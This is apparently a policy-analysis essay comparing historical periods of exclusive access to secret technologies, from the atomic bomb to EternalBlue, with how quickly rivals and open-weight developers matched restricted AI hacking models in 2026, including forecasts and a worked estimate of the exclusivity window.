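| GPS accuracy | March 1990 | 2 years | 5.8 years | 10 years | January 1996 | Workaround |
| Satellite images, 10 m | August 1960 | 1.9 years | 25½ years | 34½ years | February 1986 | French substitute |
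| Satellite images, 1 m | July 1963 | – | 36 years | 31 years | September 1999 | Release, after Russian sales |
| EternalBlue | 2012 or earlier | Unknown | Over 5 years | Over 5 years | April 2017 at the latest | Theft |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 6 months | 6 months | 9 months | August 2019 | Copy made from a published paper |
| Claude Mythos Preview | By April 2026 | 2 weeks to 5 months | 5 to 7 months | Over 8 months | August to November 2026 | Rival and open-weight models |

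Where no law applied, the restriction period is how long official secrecy lasted. The rival lag for GPS runs from December 1993, when the system entered service, but the other GPS figures run from the day the military began degrading the civilian signal. The flaw in SHA is left out because outsiders don't know when the NSA found it.

### Typical lengths

The next table leaves out the two AI models because the older cases are meant to help predict how such models will fare.

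| Measure | Cases | Shortest | Longest | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival lag | 7 | About zero | 4½ years | 2.3 to 3.1 years |
| Public lag | 12 | 1¼ years | Over 83 years | 15½ years |
| Restriction period | 12 | 1¼ years | Over 80 years | 15 years |
| Time from start to effective end | 12 | 1½ years | 36 years | 8 to 12½ years |

The first and last medians are ranges because Germany surrendered before it had a proximity fuze, and it might have needed a few more months or many more years to get one. The last row is also the hardest to interpret, because it combines advantages over the Soviet Union with advantages over civilian users such as fishing boats.

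The rival lags cluster, with five of the seven between 1.9 and 4½ years. But each lag measures only how long the fastest rival took, and that rival was always a large industrial state at war or preparing for one. Britain took seven years to match the American atomic bomb and Pakistan almost 53, so a typical country's lag is much longer than those in the table.

Public lags are far more scattered. Five ended within about six years, four took between 15 and 36 years, and three have not ended. The public therefore waited decades in only about half the cases, contrary to the common impression. Rivals usually had the technology before the public did, often long before. GPS is an exception, because Russia completed its satellites in early 1996, around the time the US Coast Guard first declared its correction service operational. The two AI models are closer to GPS than to the bomb, because GPT-2's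 first known copy was also public, and open-weight developers matched Mythos Preview within months of the first closed-weight rival.

The median public lag and median restriction period are nearly equal, but this is a coincidence. GCHQ kept its version of RSA secret for more than twenty years after the public had RSA, while Congress opened nuclear reactors to companies several years before any company had one supplying power to the grid.

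### Possible causes

The Modern War Institute at West Point, the American military academy, argues that rivals were slow to copy earlier technologies because the physical prerequisites were scarce, not because they lacked the ideas. The argument holds for private groups and the bomb, but it is less convincing for states, since the Soviet Union overcame its uranium shortage in four years. Two other cases don't fit at all. Reactors also need uranium and a large plant, but a company was running a reactor after 15 years because the law allowed it. Differential cryptanalysis needs no materials, yet outsiders took 16 years to find it.

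Use exposes some capabilities but not others. A German who picked up a strip of Window had the whole secret, but German engineers who recovered a magnetron still needed two years to get a working radar into service because they also had to build the factories. The NSA used EternalBlue for over five years before the public saw it. Anyone could watch a spy satellite pass overhead without learning how to build its camera. Exposure shortens exclusive use only if it gives the opponent most of what it needs.

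The table offers little evidence that secrets last longer when fewer outsiders are capable of finding them. Outsiders found RSA much sooner than differential cryptanalysis, although far fewer people were doing public research in cryptography at the time. EternalBlue stayed secret even though a great many people examine Windows for flaws. Only one rival was capable of matching the American hydrogen bomb, and it did so in three years. The number of outsiders probably matters, but nobody has counted how many were looking for the same thing in each case.

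Civilian demand seems to shorten exclusive use in two ways. It funds substitutes, such as the GPS correction service, and it gives governments a reason to relax their rules, as they did for ship's radar and nuclear power. Encryption and Window don't fit this pattern. The controls on DES lasted 21 years, even though companies wanted to sell encryption abroad and foreign customers wanted to buy it. Window had no civilian use, yet it was lying in German fields after 15 months.

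An idea or a computer file is easy to copy, but someone has to have the idea or get hold of the file first. That took 16 years for differential cryptanalysis and over five for EternalBlue. After the first escape, easy copying shortens the time to general availability. PGP spread around the world soon after its release, and North Korea and Russia were using EternalBlue within about ten weeks of its publication. A second atomic bomb, by contrast, needs as much plutonium as the first. This difference is probably the main reason the gap between rivals getting the technology and the public getting it was so long for the bomb and so short for AI models.

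Knowing that something is possible saves a rival from doubting whether to try, but it is most useful to those who already have the means to act on it. Hiroshima removed that doubt for the Soviet Union, and Diffie and Hellman's description of the public-key problem led to RSA in ten months. Yet every state learned about Hiroshima on the same day, and most of those that later built a bomb took decades. Outsiders could tell from the published tables inside DES that IBM had been careful about something, but the tables didn't help them work out what.

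The 13 older cases are too few to separate these six causes, which can combine in 64 ways if each is either present or absent. Brow had the same difficulty on a smaller scale, with three technologies and four explanations: the political context, the industrial base, security, and how well the technology fitted into a wider system. Scarce materials and cheap copying have the most believable mechanisms, and both mainly affect the public lag. The rival lag seems to depend more on how badly the best-equipped rival wants the technology.

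### Why the medians are fragile

These are the famous cases, not a random sample. Technologies that rivals copied within weeks are easily missed because they left little to write about, and capabilities that are still secret can't be included at all. If GCHQ had never released its papers, RSA would look like an ordinary academic invention with no period of exclusive use.

Many of the cases are also linked, so the table's thirteen rows provide less evidence than thirteen independent cases would. The same two countries built the first atomic and hydrogen bombs, in the same order, with some of the same scientists. The two rows for satellite images describe one industry. Britain or the United States led in every older case, so the table includes no technology that the Soviet Union or China had first.

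The median public lag depends heavily on one coding decision. It is 15½ years if we count the proximity fuze and both nuclear bombs, which ordinary people can't lawfully buy and mostly wouldn't want. If we count only capabilities that have some lawful use outside the armed forces or that the public obtained anyway, those three weapons drop out. The nine remaining lags are 1¼, 3.3, 5, 5.8, 6, 15, 16, 25½ and 36 years, with a median of 6. Neither rule is wrong, but someone who wanted to argue that exclusive use is brief, or that it is long, could choose the rule that supports their case.

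The lags also depend on what counts as an equivalent technology. If a rival to GPS has to keep working for more than a few years, GLONASS no longer counts and the rival lag rises from two years to 23. That raises the median rival lag by about a year, to between 3.1 and 4.1 years. The hydrogen bomb's lag, by contrast, falls from three years to less than two if it is counted from the first American device that an aircraft could carry.

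### Larger studies of how weapons spread

Political scientists have assembled much bigger samples, though they measure something slightly different. *Arms Diffusion, War, and Repression* (Hariri and Wingender, 2025) records when each country adopted 29 kinds of weapon between 1816 and 2023, from flintlock muskets to armed drones. It measures the adoption lag, the time between a weapon's first adoption anywhere and its adoption by a given state. For example, France adopted artillery with a recoil mechanism in 1898 and Germany in 1904, so the German lag was six years.

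The average lag for countries at the technological frontier was between five and ten years. This is longer than the median rival lag here because it averages over several leading countries instead of taking only the first to catch up. It also counts weapons that a country bought. The average overstates how long the leader stays alone, but it is probably the better estimate of how long an advantage lasts over most serious competitors.

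Hariri and Wingender also studied what leads countries to adopt weapons sooner. Considered separately, wealth, industrial resources, democracy, war and a neighbour with the weapon were each associated with adoption four to seven years earlier. When they compared each country with itself at other times, only war and a better-armed neighbour still made a clear difference. Being at war within ten years of the invention brought adoption forward by about 2½ years. This supports the impression from radar and the atomic bomb that fear shortens the rival lag. Success in battle also speeds adoption. Few states copied Prussia's breech-loading rifle until it helped defeat Denmark in 1864 and Austria in 1866, and by 1870 nearly every state had one.

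Their data have the same problem with censored cases. When a state had never adopted a weapon, the researchers either excluded the case or assumed a lag of 50 years, depending on the analysis. Assuming 50 years for the three unfinished public lags in the table would lower the average from 29 years to 22 and leave the median at 15½. The dataset also covers only conventional weapons. The updated version, *Introducing the COW Arms Technology Data, 1816–2023* (2026), adds ballistic missiles and raises the total to 31, but still includes nothing like a cipher or a software exploit.

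A country can have a technology without being able to use it well. The political scientist Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory holds that an innovation spreads more slowly when it costs more money and when armed forces have to reorganise to use it. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), he gives the example of the aircraft carrier. Britain invented it in 1918 but used its aircraft mainly as spotters for battleships. The American and Japanese navies turned it into a mobile airfield, and the Soviet Union tried for decades to operate carriers and failed. Some of the rival lags in the table would be longer if they were measured to the point when the rival could use the technology well. The Soviet Union had an atomic bomb in 1949, but two years later it had only a handful that it could deliver.

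But an organisation's ability to change is hard to measure. Critics in H-Diplo, a forum for diplomatic historians, objected to Horowitz's use of terrorist groups' age to measure their flexibility, and argued that size would be a better guide.

Horowitz also expects purely military technologies to spread more slowly than commercial ones, and hardware more slowly than software. The first expectation is common, but Schmid (2017), in *The Diffusion of Military Technology*, found evidence against it. He used patent citations to compare the spread of military and civilian inventions, and found no significant difference after controlling for other factors. Whether a government agency or a company owned the patent also made no significant difference. This evidence is useful for understanding published inventions, but it tells us little about exclusive use, because a government that wants to keep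 a technology to itself does not publish a patent on it.

*Why China has not Caught up yet* (2018), by Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, poses a more serious challenge to the idea that rivals catch up quickly. Germany built battleships comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought* before the First World War, but China has had much more trouble imitating American stealth fighters, despite global supply chains and cyber espionage. The paper argues that weapons have become so complex that plans and samples no longer save an imitator much time or money. *Imitation, innovation, disruption* (2019), by the same two scholars, says this applies above all to ships and aircraft meant to operate against capable opponents. If they are right, the rival lags of the 1940s and 1950s are a poor guide to how long it would take to copy a modern fighter.

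The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) raised the good objection that governments would not bother with export controls if complexity alone kept rivals out. It also noted that the article it discusses says little about the arms trade, through which a country can get an advanced weapon without being able to build it. AI models also differ from fighter jets. Training a leading model is very hard, but running a finished one requires far less, so an open-weight release lets others use the model without having to train it.

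It is also hard to say what ended each case. Montgomery (2020), in *Double or Nothing?*, lists four ways to acquire a technology, "buy, beg, steal or copy", and warns that none of them guarantees success. The effect of outside help depends on what the country would have managed anyway. Soviet help led China to build its first bomb with uranium instead of plutonium, but China might have tested a plutonium bomb at about the same time without it. There are few known cases in which a deliberate transfer of nuclear technology clearly sped up the recipient. North Korea got its bomb despite export controls aimed directly at it, though it took 20 to 25 years. The last column of the table therefore lists the events that came at the end of each case, which may have affected the timing less than their prominence suggests.

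### Whether history is a fair guide to AI

Most of the scholarly debate about comparing AI to earlier technologies concerns nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear age and collects criticisms of the analogy. Critics argue that a nuclear weapon is a narrow military device, while AI has uses across the economy. Inspectors can count and weigh uranium but have trouble monitoring software. Governments controlled early nuclear work, while private companies lead in AI. AI also develops faster, and people agree less about its dangers than they did about the bomb's after Hiroshima.

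Other criticisms are about method and would apply to any of the older cases. There was only one nuclear age, the surviving record may be biased, and nobody can test what would have happened under a different policy.

Hatz nevertheless defends the comparison because much of its value does not depend on the two technologies being alike. It offers a vocabulary for discussing strategy, examples of failed policies to avoid, and a reason to take ambitious proposals more seriously. This is a reasonable defence of studying nuclear history, but none of these uses involves estimating how long exclusive access will last. The duration for one technology can be applied to another only if its cause is present in both.

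On this test, the four-year rival lag in the nuclear record deserves more weight than the 81-year public lag. The public lag depends on fissile material, which has no equivalent once a developer has published a model's weights. The rival lag is the time a determined state with good scientists took to catch up, which is closer to the situation in AI. Hatz describes an argument about rivals by the philosopher Toby Ord. Soviet spies got past the security at Los Alamos, so Ord expects that AI developers with equally strict security would still leak their main ideas, and that rivals would stay close behind. The argument is sensible about ideas, but the atomic bomb also shows that a rival can have them and still need years to build the industrial plant.

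AI could also change how long exclusive use lasts. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, asks whether AI will shorten the life of secrets. It distinguishes secrets about people, such as what a cabinet decided, from technological secrets, such as GCHQ's public-key encryption, which a clever enough person or machine could find without stealing anything. The cryptographic cases lasted 3 and 16 years when only people were searching. Similar discoveries made today would probably not stay secret as long.

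RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* analyses how a temporary lead in AI might become permanent if its economic benefits let the leader invest more and pull further ahead. The older cases are a poor test of that idea, because a better radar or spy satellite did little to help its owner invent the next one.

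## Estimating how long vetted-first access to AI can last

When a rival matched one of the older technologies, the public usually came no closer to having it. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States did, but nuclear weapons are still unavailable to the public. It matched American satellite photographs in about two years, but ordinary customers waited more than 23 years after that for comparable pictures. AI is different because some of the strongest rivals publish their models' weights. Constantin reported the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro through Moonshot's own service on 23 October 2026, and the weights followed twelve days later. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks. Once a company like these catches up, the public can get a comparable model almost as soon as the company has one.

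### What happens when a rival publishes

After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, the American and Soviet governments still shared an interest in keeping the bomb from everyone else, and they later backed a treaty to do so. If an AI developer's rival publishes a comparable model, there is no similar period in which only a few powerful organisations have the capability. How long exclusive access lasts therefore depends on how soon the least cautious company able to match the model publishes its own.

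If only one company stops publishing its models, that does little to prolong vetted-first access. Suppose three publishers each have a 50 percent chance of matching a restricted model within six months. If their chances are independent, there is an 87.5 percent chance that at least one will succeed. If one of the three stops publishing, the chance falls only to 75 percent.

For Claude Mythos Preview, the rival lag was between two weeks and five months, and the public lag was between five and seven months. The two did not fully coincide because OpenAI, the first company to match the model, keeps its weights private. They coincide only when a rival that publishes its weights is also among the fastest to match the model.

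They would separate again if the leading publishers stopped releasing their models' weights. A company with a model good enough to charge for has the same commercial reasons as OpenAI to withhold the weights, and the Chinese government could order its companies to withhold theirs. The public would then have to wait until a smaller developer could afford to train an equivalent. Nobody has measured how long that would take for a model like Mythos.

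Even if a published model is too expensive for most people to run themselves, they can rent access to one like Kimi K3.1 Pro cheaply. Faisal reported a cost of about $42 per successful simulated attack, not counting failed attempts. If each failure costs as much as a success, and the model breaks into a network once in ten attempts, each success costs about $420, which would hardly deter a criminal gang.

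Removing hacking material from the training data could keep a published model from fully matching a restricted one. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes how Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before publishing the weights. Moonshot may have weakened that skill even though the model still matched Mythos 5 on AISI's networks, because AISI did not test exploit writing separately. Any such reduction would have helped less because Z.ai had already published GLM-5.3, which can build complete exploits.

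### The forecasts and how they did

The best-known forecast came from Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities. On the day of the announcement, he expected other companies to release similarly powerful models in 6 to 18 months, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). By 2 June, Anthropic had shortened the forecast to 6 to 12 months for many other companies.

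In April, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected several other forecasts in *Claude Mythos #2*. Ethan Mollick, a business professor, estimated that large organisations had at most six to nine months before the capabilities spread widely to "bad actors". Dean Ball, a policy analyst, thought the capabilities were one to two years from general availability. Mowshowitz expected developers outside the leading American companies to need closer to two years than one. On Manifold, a prediction market, the median date for public access to Mythos itself was around the start of September.

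In May, Lee Klarich of the security company Palo Alto Networks estimated that organisations had three to five months before AI-driven exploits started to become normal (Buntz, 2026, *Post-Mythos, defenders have months, not years, to prepare for AI-powered hacking*).

| Forecaster | Made in | Expected | Result by December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graham | April | Similar models from others, October 2026 to October 2027 | At least five weeks too late |
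| Mollick | April | Wide spread to bad actors by October 2026 to January 2027 at the latest | About right, if a download counts as spread |
| Ball | April | General availability, April 2027 to April 2028 | At least five months too late |
| Mowshowitz | April | Models from outside the leading American companies, late 2027 or early 2028 | About a year too late |
| Manifold | April | Public access to Mythos, about 1 September 2026 | Twelve weeks too late, if Fable 5 counts |
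| Klarich | May | AI-driven exploits becoming normal, mid-August to mid-October 2026 | Plausible but hard to check |
| Anthropic | June | Many companies with such models, December 2026 to June 2027 | First ones about three months early; "many" still open |

The results for Graham, Ball and Mowshowitz use the comparison most favorable to their forecasts. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had passed Mythos Preview by early September, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, a downloadable model, matched Mythos in November. If GLM-5.3 counts as a match, Ball's earliest date was seven months too late. Anthropic's June forecast was arguably out of date when it appeared. MTS's *Cybersecurity after Mythos*, published the next day, noted that GPT-5.5 already matched Mythos by some measures.

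Most of the errors were in the same direction as those in the American forecasts of the Soviet bomb, but they were much smaller. The insider also did better this time. Graham came closer than Ball or Mowshowitz, whereas General Groves had greatly overestimated how long the American monopoly would last.

Mowshowitz had good reasons to expect a long wait: a model as large as Mythos would need a great deal of computing power, its answers would be harder than usual to copy, and American companies had their biggest advantage in training large models. That expectation still looked right in late July, when the best American models scored more than twice as high as Kimi K3 on the exploit-building test that Shen reported. Five weeks later, GLM-5.3 was available to download. Z.ai had made most of the improvement by training an existing model further, which takes less time than building a larger one.

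Klarich's forecast is the hardest to score. Some people called October's wave of serious vulnerability disclosures "Black October", and Lambert uses the name to mark when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. But a disclosure can come from a defender who has found and fixed a flaw. A count of successful attacks that used AI-written exploits would settle the question, but nobody has published one.

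Just Security made the safest prediction, which was that restricting Mythos would only buy time because Chinese companies had repeatedly matched American models within months. The prediction was correct, but it didn't include a date that defenders could plan around.

### A worked estimate

The following estimate is for a new hacking capability that a developer gives to approved organisations first. The estimated period runs from the day an organisation gets access until an equivalent open-weight model is available.

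1. Start with the measured open-weight lag. AISI put it at 4 to 7 months in July, with a midpoint of 5.5. The figure of 6 to 7 months from Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, is within that range.
2. Add time if the capability is ahead of trend. Epoch AI judged Mythos Preview to be about 7 months ahead. Adding all 7 to the midpoint would have predicted a lag of 12.5 months, but the real one was 5 to 7, so the jump added at most about a month and a half. Rivals had evidently sped up too. The central case adds one month. The high case adds all seven, for a capability whose method rivals cannot easily reproduce.
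3. Subtract time lost before access begins. The measured lags start when the leading model is released, so they already leave out ordinary internal testing. An unusually long delay before release still matters, because rivals keep working. OpenAI held GPT-6 Astra for at least 27 days while it strengthened the safeguards, so the central case subtracts a month. The low case subtracts two, for an organisation that joins late, as Anthropic's second group of partners did in June.
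4. Allow for theft. There is no useful base rate for the theft of a leading model's weights, so the yearly chances of 30, 10 and 5 percent in the table are assumptions. The calculation also assumes that a theft ends exclusive access at once.

If *p* is the yearly chance of theft and *T* is the length in years without it, the average length is:

(1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*T*</sup>) / −ln(1 − *p*)

In the central case, *p* is 0.1 and *T* is 5.5 / 12 = 0.458. The result is 0.0471 / 0.1054 = 0.447 years, or 5.4 months.

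| Step | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured open-weight lag | 4 months | 5.5 months | 7 months |
| Ahead of trend | + 0 | + 1 | + 7 |
| Time lost before access | − 2 | − 1 | − 0 |
| Length without theft | 2 months | 5.5 months | 14 months |
| Assumed yearly chance of theft | 30 percent | 10 percent | 5 percent |
| Chance of theft before the end | 5.8 percent | 4.7 percent | 5.8 percent |
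| Average length with theft | 1.9 months | 5.4 months | 13.6 months |

Theft hardly changes the averages because the periods are so short. It matters more for planning, since it could end exclusive access in the first week. It would also matter much more for a restriction meant to last for years. If the chance of theft is 10 percent a year, the chance of at least one theft in five years is 41 percent.

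The central case agrees with what happened to Mythos Preview partly because the second step uses that model's history. Mythos 5 is a slightly better check. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out 148 days (4.9 months) after Mythos 5's release. But Mythos 5 was only modestly better than Mythos Preview, so rivals had already had two months to work towards that level when it was released.

GPT-6 Astra will be a stronger test. According to Faisal, it broke into AISI's hardest network, Zero Energy, in every completed run, while Kimi K3.1 Pro failed in all twelve attempts. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September 2026, so an open-weight model should be able to do the same by mid-February 2027 in the central case and by late October 2027 in the high case. In the low case, with only Astra's one-month delay subtracted, this should have happened by early December 2026, but no open-weight model is known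 to have done it by then. AISI expects today's best closed models to have open-weight equivalents during 2027.

### Compared with the historical medians

Based on the median public lag of the older cases, 15½ years, a public equivalent of Mythos Preview would have arrived in late 2041. Leaving out weapons that ordinary people can't lawfully buy lowers the median to 6 years, which would have meant 2032. The median rival lag is the better comparison, since a rival that publishes its equivalent ends both lags, but even that would have meant the second half of 2028 at the earliest. The actual lag was about a quarter of the median rival lag or less.

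The measured AI lags therefore deserve nearly all the weight as long as capable rivals keep publishing. They come from the same companies, the same kind of product and the past two years. But publishing was normal in that period, so the lags can't show what would happen if it stopped.

History is more useful for that possibility. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that all the leading publishers stop, and that if they do, the public waits 6 years, the narrower median. The average wait then rises from 5.4 months to about 12, because 0.9 × 5.4 + 0.1 × 72 = 12.1. The most likely outcome is still five or six months. An organisation deciding what to fix first should plan around the shorter figure, since it loses little if the period turns out to be longer.

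### What lengthens or shortens the period

Good security for the weights prevents theft, the most sudden way to lose exclusive access. Admitting more partners does not directly endanger the weights, because partners never receive them. thezvi quotes Ball's view that adversaries will try to steal Mythos and, if they fail, will eventually succeed with another model. A foreign intelligence service would probably keep a stolen model to itself, which would end the rival lag but leave the public waiting, as with the atomic bomb. If a thief posted the weights online, the rival lag and the public's wait would end on the same day.

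Limits on computing power could slow rivals, and Mowshowitz supports export controls on chips for this reason. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Moonshot trained Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, despite American controls. Maier reports that K3.1 Pro appears to use the same base model and differs mainly in its later training, including much more reinforcement learning. That training also needs chips, so tighter controls might have delayed the November match. But the controls would have to cover chips used to improve existing models as well as chips used to train bigger ones.

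Developers could agree on common release rules. Mowshowitz predicted in April that OpenAI would at first withhold a model like Mythos, because releasing it widely would push Anthropic to release widely too. But OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public within weeks, though with safeguards. Even a firm agreement between the two companies would not bind Z.ai or Moonshot. If every capable publisher agreed to wait six months before releasing weights, the central estimate would roughly double, but one company that refused could cancel most of the gain.

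Government reviews can shorten approved users' head start. The June executive order asks developers to let the American government see new models before release. If a review delays approved users' access by 30 days while rivals keep working, defenders lose almost a fifth of a 5.5-month head start.

Falling costs affect how quickly a capability spreads after someone first matches it. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports an attack on Firefox that took about $1,000 of computing. At Epoch AI's estimated rate, that would fall to about $77 in a year. The cost of hacking may not follow the general trend exactly, but even a much slower fall would soon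 put such attacks within reach of people who can't afford them now. It would also make searching for flaws cheaper for defenders.

### Beyond hacking

AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its hacking results, but its *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses outside data to put the lag for general ability at a similar four to eight months. The jump in April also extended beyond hacking. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates from Anthropic's index of general ability that Mythos Preview scored about 8 points higher than Claude Opus 4.6 after two months, a gain that had taken earlier models about six months. The scores are read from a graph, so they are approximate.

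The estimate probably carries over best to programming and mathematics. A computer can check whether a program works or a proof is valid, just as it can check whether an exploit succeeds, so developers can train models on huge numbers of automatically graded tasks.

Biology is a weaker match. AISI found that models already outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions and solving laboratory problems, and open-weight models may acquire that knowledge on the same schedule. But experiments take days or weeks, so developers can't generate feedback as quickly. Removing dangerous material from the training data might also work better than it does for hacking, since learning to program teaches a model little about growing viruses. Someone making a biological weapon would still need materials, equipment and practical skill after downloading the model. Those obstacles are more like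 the shortage of fissile material than the obstacles a hacker faces, so the effective end of exclusive access could come well after the public lag ends.
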